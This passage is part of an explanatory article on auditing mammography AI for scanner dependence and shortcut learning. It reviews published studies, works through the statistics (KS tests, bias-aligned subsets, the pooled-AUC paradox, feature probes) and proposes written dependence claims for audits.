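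Schurz and colleagues also found that three AI systems needed very different thresholds for GE and Philips machines. Applying the GE threshold to Philips images raised false positives by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. They had set each threshold to match the radiologists' cancer detection, so this mainly shows that cancers scored higher on Philips machines. It is less clear whether healthy breasts also scored higher, which is what matters for images taken ten years before diagnosis.

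By a rough calculation from the proportions above, a score that contained no information about future cancer but flagged Philips images three times as often as GE images would flag 12.8% of the women who later developed cancer, about the same as Vara's ten-year figure. To reach MammoScreen's 17.0%, it would have to flag Philips images about 13 times as often as GE images, which seems implausible. Even if it flagged only Philips images, it could not flag more than 20% of these women, so the uneven mix of makes cannot account for the four-year figures. The study by Strand's team used a different sample from the database, so its proportions may differ.

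The age of the images could also matter. The mammograms date from 2008 to 2019, so any taken ten years before a diagnosis must come from the start of that period. When Schurz and colleagues combined cancers from the earliest years with healthy women from the latest, the AUC rose for all three systems. They attribute such differences mainly to changes in machine models and software. If the 90% specificity threshold came from healthy women's images of all years, older equipment might have raised the ten-year result.

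Strand's team converted the raw scores to percentile ranks, which puts the three products on a common scale. This would remove differences between scanners only if the team ranked each scanner's images separately. The scores of cancer-free women stayed level over the decade while those of women with cancer rose, which is better evidence against a scanner effect. New equipment could explain the rise only if it mainly affected the women who later developed cancer. The rise in the last six years is therefore fairly convincing, but the small excess at ten years is much less so. The study did not check whether the early scores matched the location of the later cancer.

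The other study, led by Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital, used Mirai, a model that predicts five-year risk from the whole examination. It covered 54,014 women, 817 of them with cancer. According to HealthDay (2026), the median score among women with cancer rose from 2.1 six years before diagnosis to 6.6 at diagnosis, while in cancer-free women it stayed between 1.8 and 2.2. Scores rose by 1.13 a year in women with cancer and by 0.09 a year in cancer-free women.

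The women attended six imaging sites, which could have had different machines and different proportions of women with cancer. A constant difference between sites cannot make a woman's score rise from year to year, so it is unlikely to explain the slopes, but it could have contributed to the initial gap between 2.1 and 1.8. RSNA notes that Lehman is also the chief executive of the company Clairity.

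### Three positions on what a model may use

Hardly anyone would defend a detection model's use of scanner traces, but people still disagree about which surrounding tissue it should use, and especially about whether it should use signs of cancer risk.

On the strictest view, only the lesion should count. A radiologist can compare a marked lesion with the BI-RADS descriptions and reject it if the model is wrong. The extra views and biopsies that follow a recall also need a specific location. If the score is high because the whole breast looks risky, the radiologist has no particular lesion to check, and may dismiss the alert or biopsy something harmless. Martiniussen and colleagues calculate that about 93% of examinations in the top 10% of scores would not have cancer, so a clinic could not follow up all of them with MRI.

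But radiologists don't follow this rule themselves. They compare both breasts, for example to identify a global asymmetry, and look at earlier images. A rule based on visible lesions would also penalise a model for marking the right place four years early.

A more permissive view would let a model use any context with a real biological link to cancer. The same faint finding is more likely to be cancer in a woman at high risk, so a model that leaves out her risk will give less accurate probabilities. Combining findings with risk also seems to work in practice. Hall mentions AISmartDensity, a score that combines signs of cancer, signs of risk and the chance that tissue is hiding a lesion. Using it to choose women for MRI led to the detection of 64 additional cancers per 1,000 MRI examinations.

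However, risk changes slowly, so if density alone could push a woman over the threshold, she might be recalled at every round without anyone finding a lesion. In the Norwegian review of high scores, 11% of the examinations without cancer were in the highest density category, compared with 3% of those with cancer. High scores were therefore more likely to be false alarms in the densest breasts, though this doesn't prove that density raised the scores, because dense tissue can also look like a suspicious finding. A model may also measure a feature differently on different scanners, even if the feature has a biological link to cancer.

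A third way to decide is by the model's intended use. A finding that cancer is already present leads to a search for it, while a prediction of high future risk leads to closer surveillance. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that new American guidelines advise women from age 35 with a five-year risk score above 1.7% to consider MRI in addition to annual mammography. Breast density is a good reason for that advice but a poor reason to tell a radiologist that a breast contains cancer.

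Some products already make this distinction. According to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, ProFound AI gives one score for whether a mammogram currently shows cancer and another for the risk of a diagnosis within two years. The risk score also uses the woman's age and regional cancer rates.

This is the most workable of the three positions because it ties each permission to a decision that someone will make. However, a developer could describe the intended use so broadly that it allows everything, and Strand's team has already suggested using detection scores as alerts for extra imaging. The intended use therefore has to be specific and fixed in advance. The strict view is also right that if a tool is claimed to locate a present cancer, most of its score should come from something at that location.

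### When density includes the scanner

Even a permitted feature such as breast density can depend on the scanner. *A practical work around for breast density distribution discrepancies between mammographic images* (Wagner, Cockmartin et al., 2025) measured density with the same commercial software at three Belgian screening centres, each with a different make of machine. The 10% of women with the densest breasts had values above 16.1% on the Siemens machine, 13.6% on the GE machine and 13.8% on the Hologic machine. If a programme applied the GE cut-off to the Siemens images, it would select about one woman in six instead of one in ten.

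The comparison assumes that the three centres see similar women. This is plausible because the centres lie within 50 km of each other, but the researchers could not confirm it. They cite an earlier study of 20 women that found no difference between GE and Hologic machines, which agrees with their own result for those two makes. The earlier study did not include Siemens machines.

British data show the same pattern but have a similar weakness. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) found that the densest quarter of women had densities above 11.5% on Siemens machines, 9.37% on Hologic and 9.05% on GE. The women examined on Siemens machines were about two years older, which would normally mean less dense tissue, but their compressed breasts were also thinner, so some of the difference may be real.

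In the same study, researchers trained networks to recognise the densest quarter of breasts from processed images, and the networks did worse on makes of scanner they had not been trained on. A network trained on Hologic images reached an AUC of 0.98 on other Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and only 0.56 on GE images. A network trained on GE images reached 0.97 on GE images and no more than 0.68 on the other two makes. Retraining the Hologic network on five other sets of women changed its AUC by less than 0.01, so the choice of women in training does not explain the drops.

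However, Eriksson and colleagues trained a density tool separately for each type of machine and found no significant differences in average density across nine types of mammogram, so calibration evidently helps. But they adjusted the comparison for X-ray tube voltage, among other things, which may have removed part of the machine's effect. They also compared pairs of mammograms taken minutes apart in 11,409 women and found that differences in positioning alone changed the measured density considerably. A change in measured density between two examinations may therefore come from positioning rather than from the tissue or the scanner.

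A woman's true breast density affects her chance of cancer, the visibility of any lesion and the pixels of her mammogram. A cancer also affects the pixels, through the lesion and its effects on nearby tissue. The scanner affects the pixels but not the density or the cancer, and the model computes its score from the pixels. Scanner and cancer are still correlated in the data, because both the scanner and the share of cancers differ between clinics.

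A scanner can also affect a score without the shortcut, because the model may overestimate a woman's density on that scanner and raise her score accordingly. This can happen even if cancers are perfectly balanced across scanners in the training data.

The error also varies from woman to woman. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for each percentage point of measured density. If the Belgian centres do see similar women, the median woman would measure 0.9 points higher on the Siemens machine than on the GE machine, and her predicted odds would be 9% higher. For a woman at the 90th percentile, the difference would be 2.5 points and her predicted odds would be 28% higher. A check of the average score could miss most of this variation.

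For a risk model, such shifts could change the advice many women receive. Cancer-free women in Lehman's study had median scores of 1.8 to 2.2, close to the guideline's threshold of 1.7%. If the two scales are comparable, a small change in measured density would move many women across that threshold.

Adjusting for measured density when comparing scanners would help account for differences between the women clinics may serve, but it would also hide any scanner effect that acts through measured density. Images of the same woman on two scanners, taken close together, avoid this problem because her true density is nearly the same in both. When such pairs are unavailable, genetic data might help, because scanners cannot alter it. *Area and Volumetric Density Estimation in Processed Full-Field Digital Mammograms* suggests calibrating density measures against genetic variants linked to density and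 cancer risk.

### Writing the claim before testing

If an auditor decides what is acceptable only after seeing the results, almost any dependence can be explained as biology. A written dependence claim prevents this. It is a dated statement of what the model may use, how its score should behave and which results would contradict it. An auditor can write one in five steps:

1. State what the score means, which women it covers and what the clinic will do with it. "Supports breast cancer screening" is too vague, whereas "expresses suspicion of a cancer present at this examination, and leads to recall above the threshold" can be tested.
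2. List the scanners it covers, including software and processing versions. ProFound, for instance, could analyse only 119 of 242 examinations in the study mentioned above, because the others came from incompatible machines.
3. Decide for each feature whether the model must use it, may use it, may use it under a condition or may not use it.
4. Set limits for the scanner effect and the lesion effect, the average changes in the score, in log-odds, when only the scanner or only the lesion changes. Ask for separate results for dense and less dense breasts, so that opposite errors cannot cancel out.
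5. Fix the test images, the threshold and the analysis, then have someone outside the development team keep a copy.

For a detection model, the claim might be that changing only the scanner shifts the average score by less than 0.1 in log-odds and keeps the recall rate between 2.7% and 3.3%, while removing only the lesion lowers the score by at least 1.0. These figures are invented, and a programme should set its own based on how many extra recalls and missed cancers it could accept.

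The permissions for two common uses might look like this:

| Feature | Detecting a present cancer | Predicting future cancer | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the lesion | Must use | May use | For detection, the score hardly falls when the lesion is removed |
| Distortion, skin or nipple changes | May use | May use | Old surgical scars raise the score as much as cancers do |
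| Difference from the other breast | May use | May use | The score rises when only the processing of one breast changes |
| Change since an earlier image | May use | May use | The score rises when only the scanner has changed between examinations |
| Density and tissue pattern | Only to help interpret a finding | May use | For detection, dense breasts without any finding often exceed the threshold; for prediction, the same woman's risk changes with the scanner |
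| Traces of the machine | May not use | May not use | The scanner effect exceeds its limit |

The right-hand column describes changes in the score rather than places in the image. Filtering the pixels inside or outside a marked region can help locate the information a model uses, but researchers still have to state, as part of their claim, whether the model is allowed to use it.

The claim should also include a rule for how the auditor will treat uncertain results. If the limit for the scanner effect is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05 with a 95% confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.20, the model has neither passed nor failed, and the auditor needs more images. If the developer wants to change a permission after seeing the results, the revised claim needs a new date and a test on images that nobody used the first time.

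## Auditing the data and the scores for scanner dependence

An auditor can begin testing a claim about what a model depends on from a table, without editing any images. Each row lists one examination's scanner, outcome, model score and, ideally, the woman's age and breast density. The audit has four checks: cancer prevalence by scanner, score distributions by scanner, AUC on two chosen subsets, and prediction of the scanner from the images and from the model's internal features. Only the last check also needs the images and access to the model.

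Tsue and colleagues applied all four in their 2023 study of American and British mammograms. It is an early study, an AI company paid for it, and its test images came from the same two sources as its training images. Later audits partly overlap with it. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) tested models on two public datasets. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial product ProFound AI on 22,673 Swiss screening examinations.

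In the 2023 study, the American images came from Washington University in St. Louis and the British ones from OPTIMAM. The scanner comparison is between two Hologic machines, the Selenia and the newer Selenia Dimensions (here "the Dimensions"). Tsue and colleagues trained three versions of their model, correcting shortcuts as they went, and examined the scanner most closely in the last.

### Cancer prevalence by scanner

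The auditor counts cancers on each scanner, separately for each site. These are the screening examinations in the training data:

| | Cancers on Selenia | Cancers on Dimensions | Odds ratio, Dimensions to Selenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 143 of 31,755 (0.5%) | 707 of 62,606 (1.1%) | 2.5 |
| Britain | 3,937 of 14,066 (28.0%) | 487 of 848 (57.4%) | 3.5 |
| Both together | 4,080 of 45,821 (8.9%) | 1,194 of 63,454 (1.9%) | 0.2 |

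In each country, cancer was more common among women examined on the Dimensions, so a model could reduce its training error by scoring Dimensions images higher. When the countries are combined, cancer is more common among women examined on the Selenia, because the British data had many added cancers and most of the British images came from that machine. An auditor who saw only the combined figures in the bottom row would wrongly expect the model to score Selenia images higher.

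The odds ratio is a better summary here than the AUC from ranking examinations by scanner alone. That AUC is 0.58 for the American data and 0.54 for the British, so both would fall below the limit of 0.60 that Toufah and colleagues used. It is low partly because most examinations in each country came from one of the two machines, but the scanner clue could still change the scores of the women it applies to.

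Prevalence estimates are uncertain for scanners with few images. In EMBED, an Emory University dataset that Kundu and colleagues examined, the share of positive images ranged from 2.31% to 4.76% across scanners. The highest figure comes from 19 positives among 399 images, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 3% to 7%. Most of these positives had been read as suspicious by radiologists, not confirmed as cancer.

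To find out whether the model used the scanner as a clue, the auditor has to look at the scores.

### Score distributions by scanner

If a higher proportion of the women imaged on one scanner have cancer, scores from that scanner will be higher on average, even if the scanner itself has no effect on the model's output. The auditor therefore compares scores between scanners separately for women with cancer and women without it.

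Tsue and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic for this comparison. For any score *t*, let *F*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) be the share of examinations on scanner A that score *t* or lower, and *F*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) the same share on scanner B. The KS statistic is the greatest gap between these cumulative shares:

*D* = max<sub>*t*</sub> |*F*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) − *F*<sub>B</sub>(*t*)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The final model generally gave Dimensions examinations higher scores than Selenia examinations in both countries, although the difference was less clear among American cancers.

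The Swiss audit found a much larger difference. ProFound AI scores examinations from 0 to 100, and the median score was 10 on a Siemens machine, 8 on a GE and 3 on a Philips. At least 75% of Philips examinations scored 9 or lower, while at most half of Siemens examinations did, so the KS statistic for these two machines was at least 0.25. At a threshold of 23, the product flagged 23.5% of Siemens examinations and 5.0% of Philips examinations, a gap of 18.5 percentage points. The greatest gap was therefore well below the threshold. A screening programme should look at both the KS statistic and the gap at the threshold, because only the gap at the threshold directly affects recalls.

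Cancers scored lower on the Philips machine too. The median score for cancers that radiologists had found at screening was 28 on Philips, 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE. At the same threshold, the product missed 12 of 33 such cancers on Philips, 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE.

Different women attended each machine, so differences between the women could explain the gap in scores. Breast density does not seem to explain it. Radiologists recorded dense breasts somewhat more often on Philips than on Siemens, which would usually raise the Philips scores. After Blum and colleagues adjusted for density, age, family history, earlier breast surgery and whether it was the woman's first screening, the mean score was still 6.4 on Philips, compared with 16.6 on Siemens and 15.8 on GE. An auditor can instead resample the test examinations until the groups match, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023)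 did for age, race and disease prevalence in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. This removed part of the differences in error rates between groups of patients. Neither method can correct for unrecorded differences, so a gap that remains is still not a measurement of the scanner effect.

A score gap between scanners also doesn't show that the model learned a shortcut. ProFound AI's training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, according to an executive of the company that makes it. The Philips scores could be low because the model had seen few Philips images, which would be sensitivity to an acquisition shift. To call it a shortcut, an auditor would need to know the cancer prevalence for each scanner in the training data, which the company has not published.

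Chance alone produces some gap in small groups. The American test set had 14 cancers on the Selenia and 88 on the Dimensions, so the KS statistic has to exceed about 0.39 to be significant at the usual 5% level. For the 3,994 and 7,497 non-cancers, the threshold is about 0.03. Non-cancers are therefore much more informative in ordinary screening data. But with so many of them, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so the auditor should judge its size.

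Kundu and colleagues used a coarser comparison, measuring on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly the scanner was associated with the true label and with the model's prediction. The association was 0.026 with the label and 0.027 with the prediction in EMBED, and 0.043 and 0.035 in the RSNA challenge dataset. If the models had exaggerated the link between scanner and cancer, the association with the prediction should have been clearly stronger than with the label. But this measure depends only on whether a score is above the threshold, so it would miss shifts that don't cross it.

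### Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting subsets

If a model gives images higher cancer scores because they come from the Dimensions rather than the Selenia, it should do especially well on the bias-aligned subset, where all the cancers come from the Dimensions and all the non-cancers come from the Selenia. In the bias-conflicting subset, the cancers come from the Selenia and the non-cancers from the Dimensions, so the same tendency raises the scores of non-cancers and makes the ranking worse.

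| | Bias-aligned subset | Bias-conflicting subset | Difference in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 88 cancers, 3,994 non-cancers | 14 cancers, 7,497 non-cancers | 0.083 |
| Britain | 56 cancers, 1,259 non-cancers | 534 cancers, 31 non-cancers | 0.102 |

If the scores were normally distributed and the scanner shifted them all by the same amount, these differences would correspond to shifts of about 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. The American figure is very uncertain because one group has only 14 cancers. By a rough calculation, its 95% margin is at least ±0.1, so the difference could be due to chance. The British figure is less likely to be due to chance, but it depends on 31 non-cancers from a cancer-enriched collection.

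Harder cases on one machine can produce the same result. If non-cancers score alike on both scanners but the Selenia's cancers happen to be subtler, the model might rank a Dimensions cancer above a non-cancer 90% of the time and a Selenia cancer only 80% of the time. The bias-aligned AUC would then be 0.90 and the bias-conflicting AUC 0.80, a difference of 0.10 with no scanner effect.

An auditor can separate these explanations to some extent by comparing the same cancers with the non-cancers from each scanner. For the American test set, Tsue and colleagues give the AUC within each scanner. The other two values follow from the overall AUC of 0.882 and the difference of 0.083:

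| | Against Selenia non-cancers | Against Dimensions non-cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Selenia cancers | 0.925 | about 0.84 |
| 88 Dimensions cancers | about 0.93 | 0.860 |

The bottom row uses the same 88 cancers throughout, so the drop from 0.93 to 0.86 must come from the non-cancers, which score higher on the Dimensions. This result doesn't depend on the 14 Selenia cancers, and it is better evidence of scanner dependence than the headline difference. The women imaged on the two machines may still have differed in breast density or age.

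In the left-hand column, the model does about equally well on cancers from the two machines. If it gave every Dimensions image the same bonus, it should have done better on the Dimensions cancers. Either the model doesn't work that way, or the cancers on the Dimensions were harder to see and this hid the bonus. One group has only 14 cancers, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Why a pooled AUC can exceed every site's own AUC

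The same comparison of pairs explains why the original version of the model had an AUC of 0.838 on American screening examinations and 0.892 on British ones, but 0.945 on the two together. Tsue and colleagues call this the AUC paradox.

In an invented example, two sites each contribute 1,000 examinations, with 200 cancers at site 1 and 800 at site 2. At both sites, the scores of cancers and non-cancers are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the AUC is 0.70, so cancers score 0.74 higher on average. For some technical reason, every score at site 2 is 1 higher than it would be at site 1.

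The pooled AUC compares each of the 1,000 cancers with each of the 1,000 non-cancers. If a cancer's curve is centred *d* above a non-cancer's, the cancer scores higher with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *x*. There are four kinds of pair:

| Cancer from | Non-cancer from | *d* | Probability that the cancer scores higher | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
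| Site 2 | Site 1 | 1.74 | 0.89 | 64% |
| Site 1 | Site 1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 16% |
| Site 2 | Site 2 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 16% |
| Site 1 | Site 2 | −0.26 | 0.43 | 4% |

The weighted average is 0.81, even though the model is no better at finding cancer than it was at either site. The average is high because most pairs match a cancer from the high-scoring site with a non-cancer from the low-scoring one.

Pooling can also lower the AUC. If both sites had the same prevalence, each kind of pair would make up a quarter of the total and the pooled AUC would be 0.68, slightly too low. If the high-scoring site had the 20% prevalence and the other site had the 80%, the pooled AUC would be only 0.53.

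In the real test data, British cancers paired with American non-cancers made up 77% of all pairs. The reported figures imply that the original model ranked about 98% of those pairs correctly, but only about 61% of the pairs of American cancers with British non-cancers. A hospital that relied on the pooled 0.945 would have badly overestimated the model's performance on its own patients.

Tsue and colleagues found no such paradox for the scanner. In the final model, the American AUC of 0.882 lay between the AUCs for the two scanners. This is weak reassurance, because bias-aligned pairs made up only 30% of the American pairs and 9% of the British ones. A scanner can shift the scores without making the pooled AUC look suspicious. The remedy is to report AUC separately for each site and scanner and to compare the scores as well, because a uniform shift in one scanner's scores doesn't change the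 AUC within that scanner.

### Predicting the scanner from images and features

To test whether a model could identify the scanner from the images, an auditor trains a separate network to do so. Tsue and colleagues' network reached an AUC of 0.978, so the images contained enough information to tell scanners apart.

The auditor then tests the cancer model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal features. Just before it calculates a score, the model reduces each image to 1,280 numbers. Tsue and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the validation images to predict the scanner from these numbers. For the final model, the probe's AUC on the test images was 0.680.

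Part of that figure could come from recognising the country, since nearly all the British screening examinations came from the Selenia and most of the American ones from the Dimensions. Judging by the screening counts, a classifier given only the country would predict the scanner with an AUC of about 0.65. But the final model's features predicted the country only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.726, and that much information about the country would predict the scanner with an AUC of about 0.57. The features therefore probably contain some information about the machine itself. Running the probe separately within each country would have shown whether they do.

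The drop from 0.978 to 0.680 does not show that the cancer model discarded most of the scanner information, because a whole network trained to detect the scanner is much more powerful than a logistic regression on features made for another purpose. A fairer comparison would run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw pixels. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* reports similar controls for brain MRI, using a probe that predicts the hospital. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.948 and 0.926 on features from trained networks, 0.956 on features from an untrained network, and 0.95 on scans shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points, with no network. Without such controls, an auditor cannot tell whether cancer training increased or reduced the scanner information in the features.

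Even a well-controlled probe can show only that scanner information is present in the model's features, not that the score depends on it. Glocker and colleagues explain that a model's last layer gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, whereas a probe learns its own weights. Suppose one feature measures how spiculated a mass is and another how sharp the scanner's images are. If the last layer gives sharpness a weight of zero, sharpness doesn't affect the score, but a probe can still use it to identify the scanner.

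In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the part of the features that a linear model could predict from a given patient characteristic, then retrained the classifier that detects disease. A probe could predict the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing the information about sex lowered the AUC for disease by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing the information about it lowered the AUC for disease the most, by 0.018. The odds ratio between a characteristic and a disease explained about half of the variation in these losses, while the probe's accuracy predicted them poorly.

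If scanners behave similarly, the prevalence table is a better guide than the probe to which technical clues to investigate. But Kim and colleagues studied characteristics of patients rather than scanners, and their method removes only linear traces, so a more flexible classifier could still detect sex almost perfectly afterwards.

Other work suggests that readable scanner information isn't necessarily harmful. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 encoders on images of blood cells. Probes could identify the scanner from all 11, but how well they did had almost no correlation (−0.09) with how much each encoder's performance fell on other datasets. In mammography, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) plotted the features of five encoders. The images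 grouped by dataset for all five, including the two that coped best with unfamiliar datasets. However, the grouping was judged by eye, and the datasets differ in their patients as well as their machines.

A low probe result doesn't rule out scanner information in the features either. *ShortKit-ML* reports tests in which linear probes failed to detect patients' race in features where several other methods found it. The information may have been spread across the features in a way that a simple classifier couldn't use. An auditor can treat a probe result as a reason to investigate, but the model's scores are better evidence of what affects them.

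### What changed when the researchers removed shortcuts

Tsue and colleagues started with the view markers. The markers alone, with no breast in the image, gave an American AUC of 0.691. The researchers attribute this to cancer being twice as common in images without markers, but this probably explains only part of it. Based on the image counts, knowing only whether a marker was present would give an AUC of about 0.59, so the model may also have used the markers' form or position. Scoring whole examinations rather than single images could also explain some of the difference. The researchers then removed everything outside the breast from the images for all three versions of the cancer model.

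In the original version, the country was still a clue to the label, because cancer prevalence was 0.9% in the American screening data and about 30% in the British data. For the balanced version, the researchers drew equal numbers of cancers from each country during training, and equal numbers of non-cancers, so the country no longer predicted the label. For the final version, they also left out diagnostic examinations, where cancer is more common.

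| Version | AUC, US | AUC, Britain | AUC, pooled | Probe for country | Probe for examination type | Probe for scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.872 | 0.738 | 0.669 |
| Balanced by country | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Balanced, screening only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 | 0.726 | 0.642 | 0.680 |

The first three columns of results are for screening examinations. Balancing by country improved the AUC in each country but lowered the pooled AUC. It also reduced the difference between the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting subsets for country from 0.367 to 0.092. A developer who chose among the three versions by pooled AUC would have picked the original, which was the worst in both countries.

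Leaving diagnostic examinations out of the training data removed three-quarters of the American cancers, yet the American screening AUC rose again. The AUC on American diagnostic examinations fell from 0.862 to 0.809, so this correction makes sense only for a model meant for screening. The gains on American screening examinations are uncertain because the confidence intervals for the three versions overlap considerably. The British gain from balancing by country and the fall in the pooled AUC are more certain, because the intervals barely touch for the first and do not overlap for the second. But the study reports only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance in training.

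The scanner became easier to predict after balancing by country, from 0.669 to 0.723, even though the country became much harder to predict. A change in the training mix may explain this. In the original mix, the country and scanner clues conflicted, because raising the scores of British images meant favouring the Selenia, while favouring the Dimensions improved predictions within each country. Balancing made the country useless as a clue but kept the link between scanner and cancer within each country. Judging by the screening counts, it raised the odds ratio of cancer for the Dimensions in the training mix from 0.2 to about 1.7, so the Dimensions was now associated with cancer across the whole mix, as it was within each country.

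Removing one shortcut can therefore make another more useful, so an auditor should repeat all four checks after every correction. Balancing cancers by scanner as well would have been the natural next step, but Tsue and colleagues had too few American Selenia examinations to try it.

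## Testing whether scores change when the machine changes

A gap in scores between scanners may come from differences between the women scanned rather than between the machines. A better test changes the machine and keeps the woman and her disease the same. Imaging each woman on two machines would do this, but the extra radiation rules it out. Researchers have mostly used four substitutes, which differ in how much else can change along with the machine.

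| Design | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison between sites or makes of scanner | The model | The women, their cancers and the clinic |
| Comparison before and after an upgrade | The clinic, the machine and the population it serves | The individual women, and anything else that changed at the same time |
| Simulated degradation of an image | The woman, the lesion and the original exposure | How closely the simulation resembles a real machine |
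| Conversion to another scanner's appearance | The woman and, if the conversion works, the lesion | Anything the conversion changed by mistake |

### Comparisons between makes of scanner

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, ran the commercial product Mia on 275,900 screening examinations from 2009 to 2019. The examinations came from four centres, and each centre contributed images from one make of machine. These are the results for Mia on its own:

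| Make and centre | Examinations | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic, Leeds | 64,645 | 79.9% | 89.2% |
| GE, Nottingham | 69,045 | 76.9% | 89.6% |
| Siemens, Lincolnshire | 58,800 | 77.3% | 89.9% |
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 83,410 | 85.7% | 96.1% |

Sharma and colleagues describe this performance as consistent and attribute the Hungarian difference to the region. Only the Hungarian centre used Giotto machines, so the difference could come from the region, the make of machine, or both. A simple shift in scores is unlikely to explain it, because that would raise sensitivity and lower specificity, or the reverse, and both were higher in Hungary.

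The three British specificities are within 0.7 percentage points of each other, which is good evidence that scores are stable across makes of machine if all three makes had the same threshold. The paper refers to "pre-defined decision thresholds", set using data from other women. If each make had its own threshold, the similar specificities would show that calibration works, but the raw scores could still differ between machines.

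The study's main comparison is less informative about scanners. It simulated double reading with Mia as the second reader. When Mia disagreed with the first radiologist, the simulation used the original arbitration decision or, if there had been none, the second radiologist's opinion. A woman could therefore be recalled only if at least one radiologist had wanted to recall her. If Mia scored images from one make of scanner too high, the extra flags would mostly increase arbitration, which rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of examinations overall, and would hardly affect the recall rate. Kheiron Medical Technologies, which makes Mia, employed several of the study's authors, and an outside research organisation carried out the main statistical analysis.

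A smaller evaluation shows that AUCs can be similar despite a difference that matters to patients. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer* (Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) tested Transpara 1.6.0 on 17,777 screening examinations from one European institution. Rodríguez-Ruiz had led earlier evaluations of the same product.

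| | Siemens | Hologic |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 12,125 | 5,652 |
| Cancers | 81 | 33 |
| AUC (95% confidence interval) | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.96) | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.96) |
| Median score, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 5.83 | 4.86 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 10 | 90.1% | 81.8% |
| Specificity at a threshold of 10 | 86.4% | 89.7% |

Transpara ranked cancers above non-cancers about equally well on both makes of machine, but Siemens images tended to score higher. With the same threshold for both makes, it flagged a larger share of both the cancers and the healthy women imaged on Siemens machines.

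The difference in specificity is too large to be chance, since it is based on more than 17,000 women without cancer. The difference in sensitivity is much less certain. The model detected 73 of 81 cancers on Siemens machines and 27 of 33 on Hologic machines, and by a rough calculation the true gap could be anywhere from 6 points in Hologic's favour to 23 points in Siemens's favour. If the scores were normally distributed, a uniform shift large enough to explain the difference in specificity would change sensitivity by only 3 to 4 points, so part of the observed 8-point gap is probably chance.

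Riveira-Martin and colleagues conclude that Transpara's accuracy does not depend on the equipment. They suggest that the unequal numbers of examinations may explain the difference in medians, but unequal group sizes make an estimate less precise and do not raise one median above the other. Their conclusion holds for how Transpara ranks examinations, but a clinic that used one threshold for both makes of machine would still see different results on each.

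In the Swiss audit of ProFound AI, adjusting the threshold for each machine may not have been enough to equalize sensitivity. Blum and colleagues replaced the shared threshold of 23 with the best threshold for each machine, which was 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. Sensitivity on the Philips machine rose only from 65.7% to 77.1%, compared with 87.8% on the Siemens and 90.5% on the GE. These figures include cancers found within a year of a clear result. Because the Philips figure is based on 35 cancers, the true value could lie between 60% and 90%. The Philips images were evidently readable, because radiologists working without AI found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women on that machine and 5.3 on the Siemens.

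Testing two models on the same images helps separate the effect of the scanner from differences between patients. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this with breast MRI in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*. They trained one network on GE scans and another on Siemens scans to judge whether a cancer was beyond stage 2. The GE-trained network had an AUC of 0.836 on GE scans and 0.764 on Siemens scans, an apparent loss of 0.072. But the Siemens-trained network reached only 0.791 on Siemens scans, so those patients may have been harder to classify. Training on the other manufacturer's scans lowered the AUC by 0.027 on Siemens scans and by 0.040 on GE scans. Both drops are small compared with the standard deviations across repeated runs, which ranged from 0.085 to 0.138.

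### Differences in how each examination was taken

Examinations also differ within a single health system, because staff and automatic controls adjust the machine for each breast. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) covers 28,278 screening examinations of 22,626 women; 324 of the examinations led to a cancer diagnosis within a year. The researchers tested the 11 best models from the DREAM Challenge, an open competition, and an ensemble of them. After adjusting for several clinical factors, they estimated how sensitivity and specificity were associated with each of seven parameters: machine version, tube voltage, exposure delivered, relative exposure, paddle size, compression force and breast thickness.

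The largest effects were about 10 percentage points for sensitivity and 5 for specificity. Each standard deviation increase in exposure lowered the ensemble's specificity by 4.5 points, which means about 45 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The radiologists' specificity did not change significantly with exposure. Higher compression force lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3 points per standard deviation but had no significant effect on the ensemble's.

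Some of these parameters depend as much on the breast as on the machine. Automatic exposure control gives thick breasts more exposure, so the tissue might be the cause of a false alarm linked to high exposure. The radiologists read the same examinations without a similar loss, which makes this less likely, but certain tissue could still cause more errors in models than in people.

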